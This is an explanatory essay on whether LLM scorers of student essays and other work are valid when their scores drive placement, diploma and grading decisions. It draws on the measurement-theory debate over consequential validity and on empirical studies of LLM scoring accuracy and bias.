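# Consequential validity of LLM judges whose scores drive decisions about people

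## What an LLM scorer produces and what validity means

An LLM scorer is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text replies, that someone has prompted or fine-tuned to rate a piece of work. It is usually called an LLM judge when it rates another model's output. Schools, employers and academic reviewers use LLM scorers on essays, exam answers, job applications and research papers. The score is sometimes only advice, but sometimes it determines which course a student takes or whether an applicant gets an interview.

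Consequential validity concerns how the effects of using a score bear on whether people are right to interpret and use it as they do. The idea belongs to educational measurement, the discipline behind school and admissions tests, and is older than LLMs. Automated essay scoring, in which software scores written answers, is also older than LLMs. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) traces it to Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page described in 1966 and designed to reduce the time teachers spent marking.

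### From essay to number

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested LLM scorers in nearly the simplest form possible. They gave 22 models argumentative essays that American students in grades 6 to 10 had written about a source text. Each model received an instruction to act as an expert rater and score from 1 to 6 using only the rubric, then the rubric itself (a description of the writing expected at each level), then the essay. The models received nothing else, not even the source text. They returned a whole number and a one-sentence rationale for each essay.

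In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) at the testing company ETS gave GPT-4 somewhat more information. They supplied the question as well as the rubric and the answer, and asked for a score with three short reasons. They also told it to give a 0 to any answer that was off topic or would frustrate a high school English teacher. A prompt can also include sample responses with expert scores, but both teams used zero-shot prompts, which contain no such examples.

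The number in the output is a piece of generated text, and a second program has to find it there. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a weakness of this arrangement as typical of LLM-based scoring: the score can shift with the wording of the prompt, how the software picks each next word, and how it cuts text into pieces. Rangel and Davalos forced the output into a fixed format where they could, and still wrote a parser with fallbacks, the last of which looked for a digit. Casabianca and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, and GPT-4 still did not always return the same score on repeated runs.

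The written explanation must also be interpreted with care. Both teams' output formats put the score before the explanation, so a model that does no reasoning beforehand produces the score before it starts to explain it. The explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at the score.

### Three ways to build a scorer

The oldest design uses features that people choose by hand. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, are frank that essay-scoring engines do not read and understand essays as humans do. A human rater can judge fluency or diction directly. An engine has to use something countable that tends to go along with them. Page had names for the two: "trin" for the intrinsic quality and "prox" for the approximation. His own early prox was the fourth root of the number of words in the essay. ETS's e-rater engine uses a richer set, including errors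 in grammar, usage, mechanics and style as a share of the essay's words. Developers then fit a statistical model to essays that humans have already scored, in the simplest case a weighted sum

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k,$$

where each $f$ is a feature and the fitting procedure picks the weights $w$ that best predict the human score. An expert can look at the weights and object that, say, spelling counts for too much.

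A newer design still predicts human scores but doesn't use hand-made features. A language model turns the essay into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing the text, and a separate model learns to predict the human score from that list. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared this with the older approach in *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, using 17,307 essays scored from 1 to 6 and training on 80% of them. Their best scorer built on a single model's embeddings reached 0.812 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. A combination of models reached 0.822 using hand-made features such as paragraph lengths, word counts, spelling errors and the frequency of particular words. So hand-made features still predict human scores about as well as embeddings do, but this doesn't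 show whether either method captures good writing. Embeddings are also less transparent, because no one can say what an individual number in the list stands for.

A prompted LLM differs from both because, as Casabianca and colleagues point out, it has no explicit connection to human ratings unless someone fine-tunes it on them. It may still agree with human raters. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the models that Rangel and Davalos tried, agreed with the human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other, though on a sample of only 50 essays. But anyone using a prompted scorer has to check this agreement for each model and each task, whereas the older designs are fitted to match human scores.

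Without the connection, the errors are mostly in how the models use the score scale. Across the 18 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) in Rangel and Davalos's comparison, 97% of scores were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. Essays that human raters scored 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that they scored 1 received an average of 2.15. The models could often distinguish a better essay from a worse one, but they had no information about how these raters used the numbers.

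Developers can connect an LLM's scores to human ratings afterwards, for example by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on responses that humans have scored. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on essays from the TOEFL English test, clearly outperformed the more capable GPT-4 without fine-tuning. Rangel and Davalos used calibration, a lighter method that leaves the model unchanged and uses a small set of human scores to learn where each level begins on the model's scale. Knowing which LLM produced a score therefore tells you rather little about the scorer unless you also know whether and where human ratings entered the process.

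### What the number is supposed to mean

Even if a scorer matches human raters, that doesn't establish what anyone may conclude about the student from its scores. Measurement specialists use the term "construct" for the skill or quality that a score should reflect, such as writing ability or knowledge of chemistry. No one can observe a construct directly, only essays and answers, and a score can miss it in two ways. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, regards both as present to some degree in every assessment.

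Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. If a chemistry test has long, wordy questions, poor readers lose marks for their reading. Messick also included the opposite case, where something irrelevant makes the task easier, such as a reading passage the student already knows.

Construct underrepresentation means that the score leaves out an important part of the construct. The scorers in Rangel and Davalos's experiment are an example if writing from sources includes reporting the source correctly, because a model that never received the source could check this only against what it had learned in training.

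Whether a difference in scores counts as contamination can depend on how the construct is defined, so the definition has to come first. Skill at explaining mathematics looks irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but Messick notes that the American council of mathematics teachers counted it as part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Score differences caused by that skill would be contamination under the narrower definition and signal under the broader one.

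Three American associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME) jointly publish the standard reference on validity, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) stresses that this consensus definition joins interpretation and use in a single idea rather than treating them as separate steps. On this view, validity is not a property of the test itself, and the *Standards* reject the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Likewise, the claim that an LLM is "a valid essay scorer" is incomplete without a statement of what its scores mean and what they are for.

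The 2014 edition predates LLM scorers. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025) reports that members of NCME, the measurement specialists' association, asked for a revision to cover AI and automation. However, the 2014 definition of validity and the edition's five sources of validity evidence still apply to LLM scorers.

Evidence from test content concerns how well that content, including the task and the rubric, matches the construct. An LLM scorer's prompt is also part of the content, since a rule in it about frustrated English teachers changes which responses earn a 0.

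Response processes are what people do when they answer, such as reasoning through a problem or applying a memorised routine. This source of evidence also covers raters, who should apply the criteria and ignore the handwriting. An LLM's written reasons are weak evidence of how it reached a score. In the ETS study, content experts found GPT-4's reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed, and even an accurate reason may not be the one that produced the score.

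Internal structure concerns whether the parts of a test relate to one another as the construct implies. If a scorer reports organisation and grammar separately, the two scores should not simply rise and fall together. Casabianca and colleagues also include agreement with human raters and consistency over time in this category.

Relations to other variables are comparisons of test scores with something outside the test, such as grades in a later course or scores on another test of the same skill.

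Evidence from consequences covers the intended and unintended effects of using the scores, such as whether placement helps the students placed or whether teaching narrows to what scores well on the test. Theorists disagree about how much these effects bear on validity itself and how much they are a matter of policy.

In practice, these sources get very unequal attention. Casabianca and colleagues tabulated the evidence for GPT-4's scores on writing tasks from three high-stakes tests. They had figures for agreement with human raters, but no outside measures to compare the scores with, no data on consequences, and too few responses to compare groups of test takers. They concluded that the evidence could not support reporting GPT-4's scores on their own.

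### One essay, three uses

How much evidence a score needs depends on how it is used. Michael Kane, whose work sets out the chain of inferences from a performance to a decision, writes in the opening summary of *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that more ambitious claims require more support.

One essay from Rangel and Davalos's sample will serve as a case. It ran to 610 words, and their three best models all scored it 3 out of 6. Calibration, which in this instance also took the essay's length into account, raised the 3 to a 4. The human score was 5. (That is a judgement as well, and it could be the one that is wrong.)

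Suppose the student gets the 3 as feedback on a practice draft. This use assumes only that the draft has the weaknesses listed in the rationale and that working on them would improve it. Teachers could check a sample of rationales against the essays, and someone could compare revisions by students who got the feedback with revisions by those who didn't. A mistaken 3 might waste an evening of the student's work, and a teacher can overrule it. Even so, the number would be of little use to strong writers. Of the essays that human raters scored 5 or 6, the median open-weight model gave the matching score to only 3%.

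Now suppose the score of 3 places the student in a preparatory writing course. UC Riverside's *AWPE Scoring Guide* (2024) already has human readers sort placement essays into six levels. If an LLM did the sorting, the college would be claiming that this student will do better by starting in the preparatory course. A correlation between scores and later grades would not establish that, because students with a 3 might get lower grades in the regular course and still learn more there than they would have in the preparatory one. AERA, APA and NCME discuss a similar case, in which a kindergarten readiness test may correctly predict which children will cope best but screen out those who would gain most from attending. However closely the LLM agrees with human raters, the college still needs to know what happens to similar students in each course, which takes about a year to learn.

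State of Oregon's *The Essential Skill of Writing*, an undated training packet for teachers who scored student papers, calls the difference between a 3 and a 4 the most critical because it determined whether a student met the standard and ultimately earned a diploma. With a cut score there, accuracy at that one step matters much more than average accuracy over the whole scale. The open-weight models in Rangel and Davalos's study matched the human score exactly on 36 to 49% of essays and came within one point on 82 to 95%. The second range is less reassuring than it looks because it counts a 3 in place of a 4 as a success.

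A school system that withheld diplomas on this basis would also have to show that a 4 represents the writing skill a graduate needs, and that no group of students scores below 4 more often for reasons unrelated to writing. It would need a way to catch and correct individual mistakes, and it would need to consider more than the essay. ETS, in guidance on California's school tests, quotes the 2014 standard that a decision with major impact on a student should rest on other relevant information besides a single test score. Rangel and Davalos themselves advise against using LLM scores in consequential decisions without human oversight. Under Oregon's rule, the student who wrote the 610-word essay would be denied a diploma with the models' score of 3, but would just meet the requirement with the calibrated 4 and exceed it by a point with the human 5.

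## Whether the consequences of a score count towards its validity

Suppose a state withholds diplomas from students whose essays score below 4, and these students earn less as a result. Everyone in the debate over validity agrees that the state should find this out and weigh it, but they disagree about whether the lower earnings could ever be a reason to call the scores invalid.

Part of the trouble is that "validity" has two meanings, which *Whose consensus is it anyway?* distinguishes. In one sense, a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which is a factual claim about the test. Under the official definition, validity is an evaluation of how well someone can justify an interpretation of its scores. Many people, including specialists in test theory, still believe the factual sense is the official one.

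### Messick's matrix

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, wrote the account that both sides still argue over. His 1989 handbook chapter defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they take based on them. The contentious part is the inclusion of actions, which Messick had already defended in *Meaning and Values in Test Validation* (1988). He argued that people act on scores and that those actions involve values, so a theory of validity has to cover the ethics of testing as well as the science.

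In his 1995 article, Messick sorted the work of validation into four cells. In the table below, "construct validity" means the evidence and reasoning that support a claim about what a score means.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance to the purpose and utility |
| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus value implications | All of these, plus social consequences |

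In the earlier example, a 3 from an LLM scorer places a student in a preparatory writing course. For the top left cell, the college needs evidence that essays scoring 3 show weaker writing than essays scoring 4. For the top right, it also needs evidence that the score helps to decide who should take the course, and that the benefits of testing outweigh the costs. The bottom left concerns what the name of the score implies. Low "writing ability" sounds like a lasting trait, whereas "has not yet learned to support a claim" sounds like something a teacher could fix within months. For the bottom right, the college has to compare what happens to the students it places with what would happen under another arrangement, such as judging a portfolio of classwork.

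Messick explicitly denied that the bottom row makes a test invalid whenever it has bad effects. He held that bad effects count against validity only when they come from a flaw in the measurement, either construct-irrelevant variance or construct underrepresentation. Underrepresentation could do harm if an LLM scorer is not given the source text, because students whose strength is reporting a source accurately would get no credit for it. Messick regarded the bad effects of accurate scores as a problem of social policy.

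Somebody has to trace each bad effect of a score to its cause before deciding whether the effect bears on validity. Messick also applied this to good effects. If a company promises that its scoring will improve teaching, it needs evidence of the improvement.

Messick, who is usually associated with the phrase "consequential validity", warned against treating it as a separate type of validity. He thought the effects of a score were part of the evidence about its meaning. If students who failed a writing test regularly went on to write excellent reports at work, that would be a reason to doubt that the test measured writing.

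### The case for keeping effects out

W. James Popham, an American testing specialist, argued in a 1997 article, "Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept", that people who make and use tests should study the tests' effects. But he thought that counting these effects as part of validity confused a useful concept, the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores.

William Mehrens gave a medical example in the same journal issue, and Cizek quotes it with approval in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016). A man has a high reading on a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, and is treated. If the treatment does more harm than good, doctors should stop giving it, but the harm does not make the reading a less accurate sign of cancer. In the same way, a 3 could be an accurate score for an essay even if the state's diploma rule is cruel.

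The example is persuasive partly because a doctor can check for cancer by other means, such as a biopsy. Constructs like writing ability have no comparable check, so how students later perform is some of the best evidence about what a score meant. But their later performance is often also an effect of how someone used the score.

Cizek argues that the official definition of validity combines two questions that need different evidence, namely what the scores mean and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Success on one cannot make up for failure on the other. Suppose a school requires a biology exam for graduation. Strong evidence that the exam matches the biology curriculum does not show that diplomas should depend on it, and if the requirement kept more students in school, that would not show that the exam matched the curriculum. Cizek adds that no one has produced the single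 judgement integrating both kinds of evidence that Messick called for decades ago.

He still wants testing programmes to consider effects. He proposes keeping "validation" for the meaning of scores and adding a second process, "justification", for their use. Justification would consider the consequences of testing, its costs, its fairness and the alternatives to it, using methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes work. Accurate scores would be necessary to justify a use but never sufficient.

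Cizek concedes that consequences can sometimes reveal a mis-specified construct. He recounts an experiment, which the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980, in which men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line. The line was so close that the men, whose arms were longer on average, were too cramped to work quickly. More men than women failed, which exposed a flaw in the test, since arm length was affecting a score for packing speed. Cizek regards such cases as rare, and complains that people who invoke consequential validity usually mean social effects that have no bearing on what a score means.

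Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden take the narrowest position in *The concept of validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury, and nothing people later do with the reading could change this. The definition makes validity a fact about the test and directs attention to how the test works, which correlations alone do not reveal. They acknowledge that calling a test valid in this sense does not imply that it is reliable, predicts anything well or is free of bias.

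Denny Borsboom later added a political argument. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) subtitled *Frankenstein's validity monster* "the value of keeping politics and science separated". Borsboom (2017) mocks the idea that researchers can "identify" adverse social consequences as if these were subatomic particles waiting to be discovered, and doubts that testing agencies will generally end up on the good side of history. This worry is serious for LLM scoring because people disagree about which effects are bad, and a company that sells a scorer is poorly placed to settle that disagreement as if it were a scientific question.

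### The replies

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, answers that it is too late to narrow the meaning of "validity". Measurement specialists spent decades teaching courts, officials and parents to ask whether a test is valid, and these people take "valid" to mean adequate for the test's purpose. Telling them that a test is valid while privately meaning something narrower would be a "bait-and-switch".

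Her main example is the 1972 California case *Larry P. v. Riles*. School districts used IQ tests to place Black children in separate classes for pupils they labelled mentally retarded, and claimed that these children could not benefit from regular lessons. The court ordered them to stop. It accepted that a wrong placement did irreparable harm, because the classes taught social skills and grooming instead of academic subjects and exposed the children to ridicule. Shepard grants that the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence in some other context, but it was not valid for deciding which children could benefit from a regular classroom.

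Messick helped lead the national panel that later examined such placements. As Shepard recounts, the panel's 1982 report held that whether an assessment was valid for placement depended on whether the placement worked. Even a better measure than IQ, such as reading comprehension, could not be valid for placing children in classes that did them no good. This goes further than Messick's tracing rule seems to allow, since the measurement might be flawless. The most likely way to reconcile the two positions is through the top right cell of the matrix, because a score has no utility for choosing between two classes if one of them helps nobody.

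Shepard, though, calls the matrix a mistake. Messick wanted to show that validity is a single idea, but his rows and columns led readers to split it in two. Cizek separates the columns, interpretation and use, while others separate the rows, treating evidence as science and consequences as ethics. Shepard thinks neither separation is possible in practice, because people make value choices when they name a construct, define it and decide which group differences to leave in a test.

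In 1997, Robert Linn, another measurement specialist, gave a more practical reason for keeping a test's effects as part of validity. He argued that test developers give validity the highest priority, so they are more likely to study effects if validity includes them.

Kane keeps the work manageable by asking testers to write down every assumption between a score and a decision, then check the doubtful ones. Shepard describes Kane's example of an algebra test used to place college students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the algebra it requires, and that the remedial course teaches it. It also assumes, less obviously, that students with high scores would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course too. If they would, the college has no reason to treat the two groups differently. The last two assumptions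 are about the effects of the remedial course, and the case for the test fails without them.

In a passage that Cizek quotes, Kane accepts that the profession could move some of these questions under a heading other than validity, but notes that it would then have to rewrite much of its standard advice. Cizek replies that the profession should rewrite that advice, as astronomers did with theirs after Copernicus.

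Shepard responds to the complaint that no one has ever completed an integrated judgement by saying that Cizek is looking for it in a single publication, when it takes a programme of research. She cites the panel on special education and the studies of a school readiness test that kept low-scoring children out of kindergarten, but admits that such programmes are uncommon. When a tester can run only one or two studies, she wants them to address the most important claims rather than rely on whatever data are easiest to get. With LLM scorers, the easiest data to get are usually agreement figures, because they require only a set of essays that humans have already marked.

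The 2014 *Standards* mostly side with Messick and Shepard, since they count consequences as a source of validity evidence, one that Cizek calls the outlier. They also adopt a version of the tracing rule, under which someone should investigate whether a test's unintended effects arise because the test is sensitive to something it should not measure or fails to represent the construct fully. If an employment test measures skills that matter for the job and groups differ in those skills, a difference in their hiring rates does not by itself make the test invalid.

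### The same failures from two causes

In a hypothetical case, a state lets an LLM scorer decide which students meet its writing requirement for a diploma. The state defines the construct as the ability to build and support an argument in writing, and sets the cut score at 4. Of 1,000 students who grew up speaking African American English, 300 fail, compared with 150 of 1,000 other students.

One possible cause is unequal teaching. Many students in the first group went to schools that taught little argument writing, and all 300 failing essays do have weak arguments.

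Another possible cause is a dialect penalty. In this case, only 150 of the 300 essays have weak arguments. The other 150 have arguments good enough for a 4, but the LLM marked them down for constructions such as "he be working", which is the regular way to describe a habitual action in African American English.

The definitions above lead to different verdicts.

| Position | Unequal teaching | Dialect penalty |
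|---|---|---|
| Messick | Scores valid; the harm is a problem of social policy | Scores invalid because of construct-irrelevant variance |
| Popham, Mehrens and Cizek | Scores valid; withholding diplomas may be unjustified | Scores invalid, so using them is unjustified |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Test valid | Test may be valid, but is biased |
| Shepard and Kane | Possibly invalid for withholding diplomas, though valid for finding schools that need help | Invalid for both purposes |

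The causal definition leads to the odd-looking verdict of "valid, but biased". Among students who speak the same dialect, those with better arguments still get higher scores, so the attribute causes variation in the results. The definition does not require it to be the only cause. Shepard objects to allowing other causes, and asks whether anyone would accept an intelligence test as valid if scores also depended on who had practised similar questions beforehand.

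Shepard's verdict on unequal teaching comes from her view that a test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. In her reply to Cizek, she says that a specialist must know what a test is for before checking its content against a curriculum. The specialist would compare the test with new standards if it is used to judge a district's progress towards them, but with what the students were taught if it is used to award or withhold diplomas. By that reasoning, the state may use these scores to find schools that neglect argument writing, but it has a weak case for using them to deny diplomas to those schools' pupils.

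Anyone on the list could still call the diploma rule unjust. Messick's appraisal of consequences includes distributive justice, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Cizek's evidence on fairness includes whether students had the opportunity to learn what the test covers. Borsboom and colleagues would leave the injustice to a separate argument, in which the test's validity is only one of the facts.

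Once the state knows the cause, all sides would recommend much the same actions. If the scorer penalises dialect, the state should stop using it, have people rescore the essays and award the diplomas that were wrongly withheld. Borsboom's side would give bias as the reason, and the others would give invalidity. If the cause is unequal teaching, the state should not change the scorer. Raising the group's scores would hide what the students were not taught, and Messick warned that adjusting scores for minority groups distorts what the scores mean. The state should teach the students what they missed, and it should not withhold their diplomas in the meantime.

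The labels matter more before anyone knows the cause. The state sees 300 failures against 150 whichever cause is responsible, and somebody has to pay for a study to find out which it is, for instance by rewriting the dialect constructions in standard English and scoring the essays again. Under the 2014 *Standards*, that study is part of validation. Under the causal definition, a vendor could truthfully advertise its scorer as valid without ever doing the study, and school officials would probably misunderstand the claim. Cizek would require evidence of differential impact before the state used the scores, but he classes it as justification, for which he says the profession has yet to develop methods as refined as those it has for validation. For now, fewer people are likely to study a question once it is moved out of validity, which is a reason to use the word as Linn and Shepard do. Still,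 Cizek and Messick are right to insist on separate findings about accuracy and use, because the state could not tell from the word "invalid" alone whether it needed to fix the scorer or improve the schools.

All of these verdicts depend on how the state defined the construct. If it had chosen command of standard written English, "he be working" would be a relevant error, and the dialect penalty would accurately measure a skill that schools had taught unequally. That choice is partly about what schools should value, which supports Shepard's claim that values enter at the start of measurement. Borsboom could fairly reply that once the state has chosen an attribute, whether it causes the scores is still a matter of fact. But the state can't claim that the choice was purely technical, and it should tell students before they write what the scorer will penalise.

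### How the term appears in writing on AI

Researchers who study AI systems have borrowed this vocabulary, usually without the quarrel behind it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply to LLM judges a list that Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach drew up for measurement in computational systems. It divides construct validity into seven parts:

- face validity: the measurements look plausible
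- content validity: they capture all relevant aspects of the construct
- convergent validity: they correlate with other measurements of it
- discriminant validity: whether they also pick up other constructs
- predictive validity: they predict related properties that people can observe
- hypothesis validity: they support what researchers already know about the construct
- consequential validity: the consequences of using the measurements

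The list prompts engineers to consider effects when they might otherwise stop at a correlation. But it presents consequential validity as one of seven components, which is close to the arrangement Messick warned against. A researcher can complete the other six and leave the last one for later. The description of consequential validity also identifies a subject to investigate but gives no condition that a scorer could fail. The tracing rule supplies one by specifying which bad effects count against the measurement.

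Chehbouni and colleagues report that early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on convergent validity, measured by correlation with human ratings. Most of their paper concerns judges that rate the output of other models. Those ratings affect research first, by influencing which lines of work get attention and money. This is quite different from affecting whether a student gets a diploma, so a claim of consequential validity in this literature may have nothing to do with harm to the person whose work the LLM scores.

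In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues for applying an older theory, the nomological network, to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to test what LLMs can do. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. A nomological network defines a construct by its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with success at logic puzzles and with a good working memory. Researchers then check whether the scores follow the expected pattern.

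Freiesleben prefers this account to Borsboom's because it is unclear what it would mean for reasoning to exist as a real attribute inside an LLM. He prefers it to Messick's and Kane's because they focus on what people infer from scores and offer little help in working out what the construct is. Both objections are weaker for an essay scorer. The ability being measured is a student's, and Freiesleben accepts that realism about such attributes may be defensible for humans. He also says that his account would need to draw on Messick's and Kane's tradition if attention shifted to the legal or ethical implications of scores, and that shift has already happened for scores that affect diplomas.

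The contrast with Messick is also less sharp than it seems, because he placed the intended and unintended consequences of testing inside the construct's nomological network. A network for argument writing might predict that scores rise with the quality of students' reasoning and with their grades in later courses, and that dialect makes no difference to the scores of students who argue equally well. The dialect penalty would violate that last prediction, but unequal teaching would violate none, and the state would still have to decide whether to withhold diplomas from students nobody had taught to write an argument.

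## How a score comes to decide more than it was built for

A state that denies a student a diploma because of a score of 3 has reasoned from the score to the decision in several steps, and it may have evidence for only the early ones. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, called the reasoning from a score to a conclusion or action the interpretive argument, and the case for believing that reasoning the validity argument. Testers who never write down the interpretive argument tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get, even if it doesn't address the steps that matter most.

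### The four inferences

In his later work, Kane divides the argument into four inferences, which Cook and Hatala (2016) lay out for medical educators in *Validation of educational assessments*. These inferences apply equally well to a college that sends new students to a preparatory writing course if an LLM gives their essay a 3.

The scoring inference is the step from the essay to its score of 3, based on the assumption that the score captures the key aspects of this one performance. Testers usually support this inference with evidence about the rubric and how they chose and trained the raters. An LLM can invalidate it by misusing the scale, as the open-weight models in Rangel and Davalos's study did when they clustered their scores in the middle. It can also apply a different rubric from the one in the prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which LLMs often relied on their own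 interpretations of the criteria and conflated separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

In the generalization step, the college assumes that a student's score on this essay reflects how the student would have scored on other essays for the test, with other topics and other raters. LLM scorers can look more reliable here than they are, because a model with its randomness turned down may give the same essay the same score nearly every time. That consistency doesn't show how well the student would have written about something else. The inference can also fail later, when the vendor replaces the model or the students change. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* warns that the people whose responses train an automated scorer may not represent the people who later take the test.

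The college uses placement essays to judge how well students will write papers over several weeks, with sources and a chance to revise. Extrapolation is the inference from the test score to that later writing, and testers support it by comparing scores with performance outside the test. An LLM could agree perfectly with human raters and the extrapolation could still fail, because both might give credit for a tidy formula that works in a timed essay but is little use in a history seminar.

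The last inference goes from the student's ability to a decision. Kane points out that an action needs extra assumptions, including some about the relative value of its possible outcomes. For example, a state might consider it four times as bad to deny a diploma to a student who meets the writing standard as to award one to a student who doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that a given student meets the standard, then denying the diploma has an expected cost of $4p$ and awarding it has an expected cost of $1-p$. The state should deny the diploma only if

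$$4p < 1-p, \quad \text{that is, if } p < 0.2.$$

The state can't tell from an LLM's score of 3 whether $p$ is below 0.2. To find out, someone would have to sample students who got a 3 and use a better method to check how many of them write well enough. If the state changed its mind about how bad each kind of mistake is, the same score could justify a different decision.

Burstein and LaFlair emphasise that the inferences in the argument build on each other, so good evidence for the later steps cannot make up for a scorer that is biased against one group. In his summary of *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane notes that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it, and that uses can change in response to new needs. People can therefore keep adding uses to a score without adding evidence for it.

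### From feedback to grades and school ratings

Suppose the college bought its LLM scorer to comment on drafts. Each comment comes with a number, and a busy instructor starts copying the numbers into the gradebook. A 3 that was meant to describe one draft is now used to judge how well the student writes in general. The scorer hasn't changed, but a single early draft isn't enough to support this generalization inference.

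*Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* says of medical exams that evidence of validity does not "travel" with an assessment tool, and mentions the move from formative feedback (comments meant to help someone improve) to summative decisions (such as pass or fail). Some developers state this limit themselves. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* concerns a checklist for surgeons learning to set up an operating robot, and concludes that the evidence supports formative use but does not yet justify using the checklist for accreditation. Vendors of LLM scorers could also state which uses their evidence supports and which it does not yet justify.

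Averaging scores to rate a school, as Texas does with state tests that software partly scores, stretches the extrapolation inference. The state goes from how pupils wrote on a test to how well their school teaches. Here the quality of the individual scores can mislead in both directions. If a scorer's errors on single essays have a standard deviation of one point and are independent of each other, the error in the average of 100 essays has a standard deviation of only

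$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.1.$$

So a scorer that is too erratic to grade individual pupils might be good enough for a school average. But if it takes off 0.2 points for the way most pupils at one school write, averaging doesn't reduce that error. Nobody would notice 0.2 points in one pupil's score, but it is twice the random error in the school's average. Even a perfectly accurate average partly reflects what the pupils could already do when they arrived.

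AERA, APA and NCME, in *Validity*, the opening chapter of the 2014 *Standards*, say that evidence for using a mathematics test to place students in courses does not establish its validity for evaluating teachers. They add that anyone who proposes a use the developer has not supported must supply the evidence for it. But an instructor who enters a score in a gradebook is unlikely to think of this as proposing a new use. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* criticizes discussion of validity for focusing mostly on theoretical uses, particularly the ones developers intend.

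### The second reader that becomes the only one

ETS's essay-scoring engine, e-rater, shows how much a scorer's role can vary while the software stays the same. It became the first automated engine to score essays in a large, high-stakes testing programme when the GMAT, the business school admissions test, began using it in 1999 (Zhang, 2013, *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*). Automated scoring was attractive because there were so many essays to score. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE, the graduate admissions test, and each wrote two essays.

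As of March 2013, ETS used e-rater on the GRE only to check human scores. If a human rater and e-rater differed by more than a set threshold, another human read the essay, and the reported score came from humans alone. On the TOEFL iBT, an English test for university applicants, the reported score combined e-rater's score with human ratings. On TOEFL Practice Online, which people mostly used to try out the test and get feedback, e-rater was the only grader.

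The difference matters to anyone near a cut score. Suppose a human scores an essay 4, the software scores it 3, and a one-point gap is too small to bring in another reader. If the software is used only as a check, the result is 4. If the two scores count equally, it is 3.5, and if the software has two thirds of the weight, an option Zhang mentions, it is 3.33. If the software scores alone, it is 3. Under a rule like Oregon's, which set the bar at 4, the student would get a diploma only if the software were used as a check.

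Zhang acknowledges that the scoring engines of the time could not directly assess argumentation, critical thinking or awareness of an audience. On the GRE this was tolerable because a human read every essay. If a testing programme removed that human, the scoring inference would lose its support for those parts of writing. Years of close agreement between e-rater and human raters would not restore that support, because humans had been judging the arguments all along. Even when the software only checks the human rater, if both give a long but empty essay the same high score, nobody reads it again.

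Zhang did not think the essay-scoring engines of 2013 were mature enough to be the sole scorer for high-stakes decisions. Such use would require a reasonably transparent scoring mechanism, a broad base of validity evidence at an early stage, and quality control that catches aberrant scores before anyone reports them. LLMs can respond to an essay's argument in ways those engines could not, so they probably cover more of what a scorer should assess. But they make transparency harder, because a prompted LLM has no feature weights for an expert to inspect.

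ETS chose these roles for automated scoring deliberately, with the administrators of each test and on the basis of research. The risk that a score will decide more than it was built for is greater when a buyer has heard only that "the GRE uses automated scoring" and takes this as a reason to drop human raters.

### From comparing chatbots to ranking papers

Researchers first used LLM judges as a cheap substitute for people who rate text written by other models. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how LLM judges have since come to label data and provide feedback for training models as well. They question four assumptions behind this use: that LLM judges can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cost-effective.

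The case for using LLMs as a proxy for human judgment depends on the quality of the human judgments they are compared with. Many studies compare LLM judges with SummEval, a collection of summaries that people rated for fluency and other qualities. The original annotators looked at five summaries together and rated each from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked LLMs for scores from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or asked which of two summaries was better. One team gave no definition of fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite a finding that correlations between LLM and human scores can look artificially high when the human raters were uncertain, for instance because their instructions were vague.

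LLMs are generally good at following instructions, which encouraged researchers to use them as evaluators without further training. But LLM judges can substitute their own criteria for the ones they were given, and can give some criteria far more weight than others without being instructed to.

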